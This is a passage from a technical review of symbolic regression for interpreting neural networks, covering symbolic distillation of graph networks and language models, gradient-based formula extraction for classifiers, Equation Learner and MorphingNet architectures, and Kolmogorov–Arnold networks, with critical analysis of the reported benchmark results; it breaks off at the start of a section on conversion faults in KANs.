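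If a message has 100 components, the argument no longer works, because the network can spread the force over all of them. Cranmer and colleagues tested this on eight simulated particle systems, covering four kinds of force in two and three dimensions. The network with 100 unrestricted components gave a correct force law in none of them. When they limited the message to as many components as the system had dimensions, the network gave the correct law in all eight. With 100 components and a penalty on the size of the messages, which pushes most components towards zero, it succeeded in six. With a different penalty, which adds noise to the messages, it succeeded in four.

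The unrestricted network predicted about as accurately as the network with two components. On springs in two dimensions, their errors were 0.047 and 0.046. The chance of extracting a readable formula depends heavily on how a network arranges its calculation, which is hard to judge from its accuracy.

For the springs, one message component came out as

1.36·Δy + 0.60·Δx − (0.60·Δx + 1.37·Δy)/r − 0.0025,

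where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is their distance. This is very nearly (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/r), which is zero at a distance of 1, the rest length of the simulated springs. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 only reflect the direction that this component happened to take. The researchers also helped the search by supplying Δx, Δy and r in place of the raw coordinates.

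Another of their fronts exposes a weakness in the selection score. For a force that falls with the square of the distance, the front includes these two formulas, where m2 is the mass of the particle that sends the message:

- 12 nodes: −142·m2·Δy/r³
- 20 nodes: (6.07 + 19.9·m2·Δx − 154·m2·Δy)/r³

The 12-node formula leaves out Δx, and its error is almost nine times that of the 20-node formula. It still gets the higher score, 0.44 against 0.42, because the score compares each formula only with the one just before it. The improvement up to 12 nodes came in one step, while the improvement from 12 to 20 was spread over four smaller ones. PySR's current default setting first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then selects the one with the highest score among the rest, which here is the 20-node formula.

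### Searching for the parts separately

Cranmer and colleagues also gave the raw data for six particles directly to Eureqa, the search program they used for most of the paper. It returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly, mostly because there were so many candidate formulas to search.

Suppose the correct formula has the form y = a(b(x1) + b(x2) + … + b(x100)), and a search must consider N candidates for a and N for b. Raw data contain only the inputs and y, so the search must test candidates for a and b in pairs, of which there are N². A trained graph network also provides the intermediate values, because one can record the output of b and the input to a. The search can then fit each function separately, which takes 2N candidates. If N is a billion, as in the paper's example, this reduces the number of candidates from 10^18 to 2 billion. At a million candidates per second, testing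 them all would take 33 minutes instead of about 32,000 years. Evolutionary searches don't test every candidate, so the actual reduction will differ.

The reduction in search also requires the network to split the problem where the law does. The unrestricted network above also had message and node functions, but its messages didn't correspond to forces, and the search failed in all eight cases.

### A formula for dark matter

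The simulated forces were all known in advance. For a harder case, Cranmer and colleagues used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. With the penalty on message size, 99 of the 100 message components shrank to almost nothing. The search then only had to fit the one that remained and the node function. Joined together, the two results give

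δ_i = C1 + e_i / (C2 + C3·M_i), where e_i = Σ (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6·r_ij)^C7).

Here δ_i is the excess density at halo i, M is mass, r_ij is the distance to neighbour j, and the C's are constants. The new formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one the researchers designed by hand, but the new formula has seven adjustable constants rather than three.

The new formula is also more similar to the old, hand-designed one than it looks. The old formula adds up all the mass within a fixed distance. In the new one, the fitted value of C7 is about 20, so a neighbour's weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops almost to zero.

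After the search, Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the original simulation data, because errors had built up over two rounds of approximation. The final formula therefore takes its structure from the network but its constants from the simulation, so it is better regarded as a new model than as an explanation of the network.

As a model, the formula generalized better than the network. The researchers repeated the work without the densest 20 percent of halos, obtained a formula with the same structure, and then tested both the network and the formula on the excluded halos. The network's error rose from 0.063 on its training data to 0.142 on the excluded halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This result comes from one data set, but it agrees with the Lorenz result, where formulas also did better than the network on unfamiliar data.

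### SymTorch on physical systems

Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiment with four particles in two dimensions, using PySR to search for formulas. They tested four force laws with two message components each, so there were eight components to recover. Networks restricted to two components gave the correct form for all eight, and so did networks that switched off unneeded components during training. The unrestricted network gave the correct form for four. These counts are generous because they include formulas in which Δx or Δy is missing.

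For two of the laws, the mass of the receiving particle was absent from the formulas, although the simulated force depends on it. The message function had learned the acceleration that each neighbour causes, where that mass cancels out, and the node function only had to pass on the total. Predictions are the same either way, so training has no reason to prefer forces. The formulas are faithful to the network, but someone who took them for laws of force would get the physics wrong. (Distillation has also shown that networks can predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.)

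A second experiment used only ten data points for each of three systems: heat spreading along a rod, a travelling wave, and a damped oscillator. Because an ordinary network did poorly with so little data, Tan and colleagues used a physics-informed network, whose training also penalizes violations of the system's known differential equation. They ran the trained network on 5,000 inputs and gave the results to PySR.

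| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(πx)·exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(πx)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005·exp(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10) | exp(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

The first two are almost exact, and the third misses a small shift in phase. The network also learned the heat equation's constant as one of its parameters, and got 0.196 where the true value is 0.200. The extracted formula implies 0.201. PySR searches only simple functions, which probably smoothed out some of the network's error. The researchers had built the differential equation into the training, so the formulas are solutions to a known law, not discoveries of a new one.

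The network had less help in the Lorenz experiment. Tan and colleagues mixed the system's three variables into ten and trained a network to predict how the ten change. Its first layer compresses them back to three, a small core network predicts the changes, and a last layer expands the result back to ten. Replacing the core with three formulas raised the mean squared error on a later stretch of the training path from 8.2 to 15.7, and retraining the outer layers lowered it to 12.7. All three errors are small compared with the data's variance of about 8,600.

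The three formulas don't look like the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the coordinates, since the first layer can learn any linear mixture of the original variables, and partly to errors in the core network. The coordinates can't explain all of the difference. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two variables, and a linear change of coordinates preserves that limit, so the products of three variables in two of the formulas must come from the network's errors or from the search.

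### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. Since 1,536 inputs are far too many for a formula search, the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then replaced each block with eight formulas.

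The researchers measured the damage by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word or word fragment as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely ones. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. They began with the blocks whose replacement did the least harm, and compared the formulas with two alternatives. One compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original block in between, and the other skipped the block.

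| Blocks changed | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with skipping | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the rise in perplexity and the formulas add little. That seems right for the blocks they chose, but it is wrong for one of the earliest blocks, where compression alone raised the perplexity by about 5 and the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

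Removing the first block worsens the result by 0.57, and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of the block's contribution. The experiment is meant to make a model faster, and the formulas explain very little because their inputs are mixtures of 1,536 unnamed internal numbers.

In Tan and colleagues' own measurements, only the versions with one to four replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, although they claim this for the versions with one to seven. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced blocks, 14.21, and is 14 percent faster. It is also faster than the versions with six and seven, and has lower perplexity. However, perplexities are only roughly comparable between models that split text differently.

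### Strange formulas for arithmetic

Symbolic distillation can also treat an entire language model as one function. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, to count the ones in six-digit strings of ones and zeros, and to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. They recorded the numerical answers and ran PySR on them. The correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, but the selection rule chose a different one each time. For multiplication it chose

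x1·(x0 + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0))).

Tan and colleagues take the extra terms as signs of systematic errors in the model. The multiplication formula gives little support for this. The fraction stays below 2 for every three-digit x0 except 132, 223, 842 and 933, so elsewhere it changes the product by about 1 percent at most. At those four numbers the denominator is close to zero, which makes the fraction very large. With the printed constants, the formula gives a negative result for 132 times 500. It's hard to think of a bias that would affect only these four numbers, whatever the other factor is. More likely, the search fitted the fraction to a few very wrong answers. Some of those errors may have come from the program that extracted the final number from each written reply, rather than from the model.

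PySR's selection rule makes this kind of result likely. If a model is nearly always right, almost all of the error of x0·x1 comes from a few of the model's bad answers. A longer formula that happens to fit one of them can easily cut the total error by more than a third. PySR's default setting then discards the correct formula before comparing scores. Selecting by the plain score can also miss the correct formula, because that score depends only on the ratio between errors and ignores how small both of them are.

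Two of the other formulas have errors too large to have a subtle cause. The temperature formula gives about 32 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 degrees Celsius, when the right answer is 86. The counting formula gives −4.8 for a string with no ones. Either the formulas contain misprints or the selection went badly wrong.

Counting is still the best candidate for a real failure of the model. The correct formula is a sum of six inputs with only 11 nodes, which PySR should find easily, so PySR's failure to find it suggests that the model's answers differ from it. Tan and colleagues mention a theoretical result that transformers of limited precision cannot count exactly in general. But that result is about strings of any length, and there are only 64 strings of six digits, so it would be simpler to list the model's answers for all of them.

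The model may well have biases in multiplication too, but a formula of this kind is a poor tool for finding them. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) reports that language models learn to multiply through a collection of symbol-to-symbol shortcuts, easiest first, and that their accuracy varies with the position of the digit. Errors like that depend on digits, which smooth functions of x0 and x1 describe badly. A fair test of any extra term would be to ask the model new questions and see whether the longer formula predicts its answers better than x0·x1 does.

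### Classifiers

The targets so far have all produced quantities, whereas a classifier produces a category or the probability of one. Suppose a network decides whether x1·x2 + x3² is above some threshold. It could make the same decisions by calculating exp(x1·x2 + x3²), or any other increasing function of that quantity, and adjusting the threshold to match. Its outputs therefore determine the quantity only up to an increasing transformation. That transformation may have no short formula even when the quantity does, and a search that tries to reproduce the output has to fit both at once.

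Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gets around this by comparing directions. If a network computes F(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is the quantity and φ is the transformation, the chain rule gives

∇F = φ′(g)·∇g.

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input, and φ only multiplies it by one number. At the point (1, 1, 0), the gradient of the test function is (1, 1, 0), and the gradient of its exponential is (2.72, 2.72, 0). Both become (0.71, 0.71, 0) when scaled to length 1. Wetzel proves that, under mild conditions, two functions with the same scaled gradients everywhere are transformations of each other.

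His method first removes the network's final step, which converts the output into a probability. It then calculates the network's scaled gradients at the data points, excluding points where its prediction is almost certain. Finally, it uses a modified version of PySR to search for a formula whose scaled gradients match the network's, without using φ.

Wetzel tried this on six classification problems with two to six inputs and known boundaries. He counts four exact recoveries and two close approximations. Direct symbolic classification, which searches for a formula that separates the labelled data, found three of the six boundaries and nothing meaningful for the others. Among several possible reasons for the difference, Wetzel suggests that the gradients provide information at every point, while direct classification learns only from points that a candidate formula puts on the wrong side of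 the boundary or too near it.

The sixth problem shows that "recovery" here means finding the correct boundary, not necessarily the original function. The true rule was x1·x2/D > 1, where D is a sum of two squares, and the method returned x1·x2 − D. The boundary is correct because x1·x2/D is above 1 exactly when x1·x2 − D is above 0, but the two functions differ, and their gradients agree in direction only on the boundary.

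The method can't recover the threshold, because adding a constant to a formula doesn't change its gradient. The user has to fit the threshold afterwards, which is easy. Choosing a formula from the front can be harder. In the fifth problem, the error was hardly falling at the correct formula, so a rule that selects for steep falls would have missed it. The method also analyzes one unit of the network at a time, so it misses anything that the network represents across several units.

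In a seventh problem, x1·x2 and x3·x4 were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. Direct symbolic classification returned x1·x2. Gradient matching returned x1·x2 + x3·x4, which correlated very strongly with what the network computed, while either product alone correlated poorly. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network is different from interpreting it. His experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the direct search used the labels rather than the network's output. A formula fitted to the network's output before the final step would probably have needed both products as well.

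## Networks built from elementary functions

Symbolic distillation requires a search for a formula because ordinary networks consist of units, such as ReLU, that rarely appear in the formulas people want. Researchers can avoid that search by building the network from sines, products and other familiar functions. The trained network is already the kind of formula people want, and a user only has to write it out.

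### The Equation Learner

*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the Equation Learner (EQL), on which many later networks of this kind build. Each layer first computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, as in an ordinary network. But within a layer, some units pass a sum on unchanged, others take its sine, cosine or sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), and product units multiply two sums. The last layer computes only a weighted sum.

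One hidden layer can represent the test function f = x1·x2 + x3². One product unit multiplies x1 by x2, another multiplies x3 by itself, and the output adds the two products, which takes only six weights. An EQL with ten units of each type has 230 weights for three inputs, not counting biases. Unless most of the other 224 become zero, the exported formula is exact but unreadable.

Training therefore adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Martius and Lampert leave the penalty off for the first quarter of training, because it can trap weights at zero before they reach sensible values. They switch it off again for the last 5 percent, because it makes the surviving weights too small, and they hold every weight below 0.001 at zero while they continue training the others. The user reads the formula off the remaining weights. For a swinging pendulum, 1,000 noisy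 samples gave 0.103·x2 and sin(−x1), where the correct answers were 0.102·x2 and −sin(x1).

A formula can describe the network exactly and still differ from the one that generated the data. One of the test problems contained the product x2·cos(u), where u depends on x1. EQL returned a sum of two waves instead. The approximation appears to rest on the identity

sin(u + c·x2) − sin(u − c·x2) = 2·cos(u)·sin(c·x2),

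which is close to 2c·x2·cos(u) when c·x2 is small. The two-wave formula used five units and the true one needs at least six, so a selection rule that rewards small networks preferred the wrong formula.

### Why training is hard

Training often ends in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, although much better weights exist. For a target containing (1 + x2)·sin(πx1) and x2·x3·x4, EQL produced a wrong formula in nine of ten runs. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, it found the right formula every time. A user with real data wouldn't know that the target contains no cosine.

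*All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) shows that training can fail to find a formula even when the network can express it. Odrzywołek found that one operation, eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y), together with the number 1, can generate every function on a scientific calculator. The exponential, for example, is eml(x, 1). A deep enough network of nested eml operations can therefore express any of these functions. Starting from random weights, training recovered the target formula in every run when the nesting was two levels deep, in about a quarter of runs at three or four levels, and in under 1 percent at five. At six levels it failed in all 448 attempts. But when Odrzywołek started from the correct weights and added random noise to them, training returned to the correct formula every time, even at five and six levels. Multiplying two inputs, x1·x2, takes eight levels,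 which is deeper than any formula he recovered from random weights.

Division causes a different problem, because a/b and its gradient grow without limit as b approaches zero. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) adds division to EQL, but only in the last layer and only by positive numbers. In this version, called EQL÷, a division unit returns a/b if b is above a threshold and zero otherwise, and a penalty pushes b above the threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the unit gradually turns into true division. EQL÷ recovered sin(πx1)/(x2² + 1) in all ten runs.

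Sahoo and colleagues justify the restriction to positive denominators by arguing that natural quantities do not diverge, so real data never include a pole, a point where the denominator is zero. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, study functions that do have poles within the range of the data, and they trace the difficulty to gradients that cancel. Suppose the model 1/(x + a) has to learn 1/x, so the correct a is 0. The contribution of a data point x to the gradient is proportional to

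a / (x·(x + a)³).

Points between 0 and −a push a away from the correct value, while all other points push a towards it, and the two effects largely cancel. Garmaev and colleagues let the weights take complex values during training so that a can move around the obstacle. They use only the real part of the output.

On four fractions with poles inside the training range, the method with complex weights had mean squared errors below 0.00001, while those of EQL÷ were above 100. The comparison may be unfair because EQL÷ also needed 37 nodes for a straight line, which suggests its settings may have been poor. PySR also handled the fractions well, with shorter formulas. Sines remain hard to train even with complex weights, because the contributions to the gradient for the frequency cancel unless the frequency starts close to the correct value.

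Logarithms and square roots add another restriction because they accept no negative inputs. *Informed Equation Learning* (2021) describes extending the logarithm to all inputs during training and penalizing the invalid ones.

All of these networks also need a list of functions chosen in advance. In *Interpretable Activation-Selection Neural Networks for Symbolic Regression of Parameter-Dependent Hamiltonian Eigenvalues* (2026), each unit selects from only 0, x and x². These functions can represent a product exactly, because x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4, but they can only approximate a sine. A longer list covers more targets but can make the right formula harder to find, as the cosine example shows.

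A close fit is weak evidence that training has overcome these problems. Scholl, Hauger and colleagues (2023), in *ParFam*, ran EQL÷ on 96 problems from SRBench, a standard collection of test problems for symbolic regression. It reached an R² above 0.999 on 75 percent of them, meaning that the mean squared error was less than a thousandth of the output's variance, but it recovered the generating formula for only 16.7 percent. Their own method, ParFam, combines fractions of polynomials with a few chosen functions and makes random jumps to escape local minima. It reached the same R² threshold on 93.8 percent of the problems and recovered the formula for 69.8 percent. The EQL÷ figures might improve with more computation, because the settings its developers recommend would have used up the eight-hour limit.

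### Units that change their function

MorphingNet, by Gao and colleagues, has units with adjustable constants that change the shape of their functions, and it does not use a function list during training. The network has two versions, which use different units.

The first version uses the rational unit

φ(z) = P(z) / (1 + Q(z)²),

where z is a weighted sum of inputs and earlier results, and P and Q are polynomials of degree 3 or 5. The denominator is never less than 1, so the unit has no poles. It can represent any polynomial up to its degree exactly, by setting Q to zero, but other functions only approximately. For instance, (z − 7z³/60)/(1 + z²/20) has the required form and differs from sin(z) by at most 0.0002 between −1 and 1. Few readers would recognise it as a sine.

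The second version uses a complex exponential–logarithm unit. Let L(z) = log(1 + βz)/β, with L(z) = z when β is 0, and let q = α + iω, where i is the square root of −1. The unit computes

J(z) = (exp(q·L(z)) − 1) / q,

and passes on the real and imaginary parts as two separate results. Different constants give familiar functions:

| Constants | Function |
|---|---|
| β = 0, ω = 0 | exponential, (exp(αz) − 1)/α |
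| β = 0, α = 0 | sinusoids, sin(ωz)/ω and (1 − cos(ωz))/ω |
| β = 0, α and ω not 0 | growing or damped oscillation |
| β not 0, ω = 0 | power law, ((1 + βz)^(α/β) − 1)/α |
| q close to 0 | logarithm, log(1 + βz)/β |

With β = 0.5 and q = 1, the unit computes (1 + z/2)² − 1 = z + z²/4. Subtracting z and multiplying by 4 gives z², so this unit can produce the term x3² exactly. Training only has to move ω slightly away from zero to turn an exponential into a damped oscillation, whereas a search over a function list has to swap one function for another.

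Each layer can use the original inputs and every earlier result, and it also contains product units like those in EQL. In a test on 40 noise-free problems, the network with rational units reached the target accuracy on 24. Without product units it still did so on 22, since it can build a product from two squares. Weighted sums matter more than product units. When Gao and colleagues limited each first-layer unit to a single input, the network reached the target on only 16 problems, and the median formula grew from 36 operations to 67.

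### Training to exact zeros

A unit disappears from the formula only if all of its outgoing weights are zero. Gao and colleagues add a group penalty to push these weights to zero together, proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. They also add a smaller penalty on individual weights.

Ordinary gradient steps tend to leave penalized weights small but not zero. MorphingNet instead uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which approximates the network by a linear function of its constants, solves the resulting least-squares problem, and repeats. This second-order method also uses an estimate of how the error surface curves. It requires a lot of computation for large networks, but the networks here have only about 100 to 2,000 constants.

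In each step, a shrinkage rule shortens every group of weights by a fixed amount. For example, a unit's outgoing weights of 0.03 and 0.04 form a group of length 0.05. Shortening it by 0.01 gives weights of 0.024 and 0.032. Shortening it by 0.05 or more makes both weights exactly zero, which removes the unit. The first 200 steps run without any penalty so that a useful unit isn't removed before it starts to fit the data.

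Some small weights remain, and it is hard to know in advance which matter. Gao and colleagues therefore combine eight cut-offs for individual weights with four for whole units, and refit the remaining constants each time. With only a single middle level, the network with rational units reached the target accuracy on 16 of the 40 problems instead of 24, and the formulas were longer. The full set of refits takes about three times as much computation.

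The method then selects the shortest candidate on the resulting Pareto front of length and error whose error is within 10 percent of the lowest. With noisy data, candidates within this margin can differ widely in their error on the underlying signal. If the noise has a size of 0.1 and the best candidate's total error is 0.1005, its signal error is only 0.01, but a candidate with a total error 10 percent higher has a signal error of almost 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the noise and remove it before applying the margin. At the highest noise level of SRBench, this raised the share of problems with an R² above 0.999 from 33 to 70 percent for rational units.

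### Shortening the formula

The chosen formula is exact but usually long, so a rewriting step searches for a shorter one. This step can replace a rational approximation with A·sin(az + b) plus a linear term, merge several units that take the same weighted sum as input, delete terms, or collect products. Only this step uses a list of functions, which has 11 forms, such as the sine, the exponential and the square root. Users can add more.

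After a proposed change, the program refits the other constants if necessary. It accepts the change only if the formula gets shorter and its error stays within a limit. The limit is 10 percent above the error of the formula before any rewriting, or 0.00001 if that is larger. If the limit were based on the latest version instead, ten changes could multiply the error by 2.6. On clean data the limit can still be loose, because a formula with an error of 0.0000001 could become a hundred times worse and still be accepted.

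The test function shows why a short formula may still need work. Suppose the network has spread x1·x2 + x3² over several squares. The rewrite that collects products calculates that two are enough, but there is more than one way to choose them:

- x1·x2 + x3·x3
- (x3 + (x1 − x2)/2)·(x3 − (x1 − x2)/2) + (x1 + x2)²/4

Both formulas equal f exactly and have two products each, but only the first makes it obvious that x3 does not interact with the other inputs. Later deletions may or may not produce the first formula. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure makes one improvement at a time, and that running its steps in a different order can give a slightly different formula.

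### Benchmark results

SRBench has 130 problems with known formulas, mostly from physics. The table gives the percentage of these problems on which each method reached an R² above 0.999, at four levels of noise. MRGP and Operon are evolutionary searches, and AI Feynman looks for simplifications typical of physics before it searches.

| Method | No noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
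| MorphingNet, rational units | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 70.1 |
| MorphingNet, complex units | 95.3 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| MRGP | 88 | 87 | 83 | 3 |
| Operon | 85 | 86 | 85 | 68 |
| AI Feynman | 74 | 73 | 69 | 12 |

The network with rational units leads by at least nine points at the three lower noise levels. But the figures for the other methods come from the original SRBench release, which leaves out newer methods. Scholl and colleagues report 92 to 93 percent for ParFam on the noise-free problems, so the lead over the best published method is probably nearer four or five points. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) also repeats the criticism that inputs for the physics problems come from uniform, standardized ranges that do not reflect the original phenomena.

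The formulas' length is a bigger drawback for anyone who wants an explanation. The noise-free formulas behind the 97 percent have a median of 59 operations and 216 constants, because Gao and colleagues counted these before rewriting the formulas. They tested the rewriting separately, on 138 formulas from four families of synthetic problems. In the table, u, v and w are weighted sums of the inputs, and each pair of numbers gives the median counts of operations and constants.

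| Generating formula | Recovered | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Operon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) | 36 of 36 | 26 / 175 | 7 / 9 | 16 / 18 |
| exp(−a(u + 1))·sin(bv + c) | 29 of 34 | 26 / 250 | 7 / 8 | 17 / 14 |
| sin(u) + v·w | 31 of 34 | 15 / 45 | 5 / 11 | 17 / 21 |
| erf(u) + c·J0(v) | 0 of 34 | 21 / 115 | 13 / 23 | 13 / 14 |

The first three families use only functions from the rewriting list, and the program recovered the generating formula in 96 of those 104 cases. These 96 cases include the formula with 519 constants that became 0.796·exp(z2)·sin(z1), and another that shrank from 1,478 constants to nine. The fourth family needs two functions not on the list, the error function and a Bessel function, so rewriting could only approximate them, though with errors below one in a million.

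These recovery rates may not carry over to problems that suit the method less well, because three of the four families are a sum or a product of two one-variable functions, and one of the rewrites looks specifically for that structure. Even so, reducing hundreds of constants to about ten is a large improvement, and Operon's formulas for the first three families were longer and less accurate.

The recovered formulas also model the data more accurately than the networks they came from. Their errors are around 10^−16, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, whereas training usually stops once the network's error is below 0.00001. Each formula is therefore a slightly inaccurate description of its network, differing from it by roughly the network's own error.

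Training also scales well. On a million samples, the version with rational units took a median of 4.5 minutes, compared with 11.8 hours for Operon. Part of that difference is due to hardware, because MorphingNet ran on three graphics processors and Operon on four processor threads. With 1,000 samples and no graphics processors, the two were equally fast.

### Exact and approximate export

Gao and colleagues also compared MorphingNet with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), both before and after export. The figures are median errors on eight problems, measured relative to the spread of the output:

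| Model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| KAN with its learned curves | 0.0049 | 0.0082 |
| KAN after export as a formula | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| MorphingNet, rational units | 0.0000079 | 0.0040 |

Exporting the KAN as a formula tripled its error on clean data and doubled it on noisy data. MorphingNet loses no accuracy on export, but its formulas are longer, with a median of 130 constants compared with 34 for the KAN's, apparently before rewriting.

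A KAN can also be written out exactly, since its curves consist of polynomial pieces, but the formula would contain hundreds of constants. ReLU networks can be written out exactly as well. MorphingNet's advantage is that its exact formula is short enough for a program to try to simplify, and the function it expresses is often simple enough for this to succeed.

Gao and colleagues argue that rewriting can be held to a fixed error only if the export is exact. That seems too strong, because a user could measure a KAN's error after each replacement and reject any that raises it too much. Curves whose replacements were rejected would stay in the formula as long lists of polynomial pieces, whereas a MorphingNet unit that can't be rewritten is still a single expression with a few constants.

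## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the conversion of curves to named functions

A user exports a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) as a short formula by replacing each of its learned curves with a named function. The loss of accuracy depends largely on how the user chooses the functions.

### The theorem and the network

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that any continuous function of several inputs, on a bounded domain, is a combination of continuous one-variable functions and addition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, start from this version:

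f(x1, …, xn) = Σ Φq( φq,1(x1) + φq,2(x2) + … + φq,n(xn) ), where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1.

For three inputs, the formula has seven outer functions Φ and 21 inner functions φ. It needs no separate operation for multiplication. For example, x·y = exp(log x + log y) when x and y are positive.

The one-variable functions in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem can be extremely jagged, even fractal. Although one-variable functions are usually easy to fit, training may never find ones like these, so researchers long considered the theorem useless in practice for machine learning.

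Liu and colleagues keep the one-variable functions and the addition but drop the fixed shape. In a KAN, each node adds up one-variable functions of the nodes in the layer before:

(value of node j) = Σ φj,i(xi), summed over all nodes i in the previous layer.

A KAN can have any number of layers of any width. A list such as [3, 3, 1] gives the number of nodes in each layer, from inputs to output. The theorem's shape is [n, 2n + 1, 1].

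The function on one connection, or edge, has the form

φ(x) = wb·x/(1 + exp(−x)) + ws·Σ ci·Bi(x).

The first term is a smooth function similar to ReLU that makes training easier. The second is a spline, a curve made of joined polynomial pieces, usually cubic. Each Bi is a fixed hump that covers only a few neighbouring intervals of the input range, and training adjusts the coefficient ci that sets its height. Five intervals and cubic pieces give eight humps, so an edge has ten adjustable numbers. Users can later divide the range more finely to get a more accurate curve.

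The theorem does not guarantee that a KAN like this will fit well, because smooth splines can't imitate fractal functions. Liu and colleagues show the problem with

exp( [sin(π(x1² + x2²)) + sin(π(x3² + x4²))]/2 ).

In *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, a [4, 9, 1] network, the shape given by the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, learned wildly oscillating curves. A deeper [4, 2, 1, 1] network learned smooth ones and had a lower error. The paper also proves that if a network of a given shape can represent the target with smooth edge functions, cubic splines can approximate the target with an error bound that falls sixteenfold each time the number of intervals doubles. The proof doesn't show that training will find those splines.

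### The test function as a KAN

A basic KAN has to build the product in the test function from sums and squares. Written as the difference of squares (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, the product takes two hidden nodes, and x3² takes a third:

| Hidden node | Edge functions into the node | Edge function to the output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = x1 + x2 | x1 and x2 | h1²/4 |
| h2 = x1 − x2 | x1 and −x2 | −h2²/4 |
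| h3 = x3 | x3 | h3² |

Substituting the nodes into the output gives

f = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4 + x3².

A [3, 3, 1] network has 12 edges. This solution uses eight of them, and the other four should be zero. Storing the eight curves takes 80 numbers, ten per edge, although each curve is only a straight line or a parabola.

Multiplying out the formula exposes small errors in the curves. If the two coefficients come out as 0.25 and −0.24 rather than 0.25 and −0.25, the first two terms become 0.98·x1·x2 + 0.01·x1² + 0.01·x2². The squared terms are left over from an imperfect cancellation, though they look like separate effects of x1 and x2.

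The structure of the network depends on the identity used to express a product. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on the product of two inputs, it used x·y = [(x + y)² − x² − y²]/2. With this identity, the test function needs only two hidden nodes, x1 + x2 and x3² − x1²/2 − x2²/2.

*KAN 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds multiplication nodes, which multiply two or more incoming values and have no adjustable constants. A network can then represent x1·x2 + x3² with one multiplication node for x1 and x2 and one addition node for x3², and the exported formula can take that form directly. In a test on the product of two inputs, a basic KAN used two addition nodes, and its method was hard to recognise from its diagram. The extended network used a single multiplication node, and all its edge functions were straight lines.

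KANs can also find compact forms that people overlook. The relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), took five layers when Liu and colleagues designed the network by hand, but automatically pruned KANs needed only two. They later explained that two layers are enough because the rule equals tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v).

### From curves to named functions

The standard conversion works through the edges one at a time:

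1. Run data through the trained network and record the inputs and outputs of the edge.
2. For every function g in the operator library, find the constants that bring a·g(bx + c) + d closest to the recorded outputs. Liu and colleagues search over a grid of values for b and c and find a and d by linear regression.
3. Replace the curve with the best match.
4. After converting all the edges, retrain the constants on the data and write out the formula.

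Liu and colleagues demonstrate the conversion on exp(sin(πx) + y²). They trained a network with five hidden nodes, using a penalty that shrinks unneeded edges, and automatic pruning then left one hidden node. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential, so the user assigned them those functions and retrained the constants. Because these were the right functions, the conversion made the model more accurate, reducing the error to the limit of computer arithmetic. The exported formula was exp(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

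A KAN can also be useful when the library lacks the right function. In another test, the target contained a Bessel function, a wavy curve common in physics. The KAN still learned the curve's shape, and a physicist might recognise it from the plot.

The same flexibility is a weakness when KANs are used automatically. Liu and colleagues report that KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic regression benchmark, ahead of only the Equation Learner. They attribute this to KANs' ability to fit functions that have no simple formula.

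### Near-ties and errors that spread

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, identify two faults in the standard conversion.

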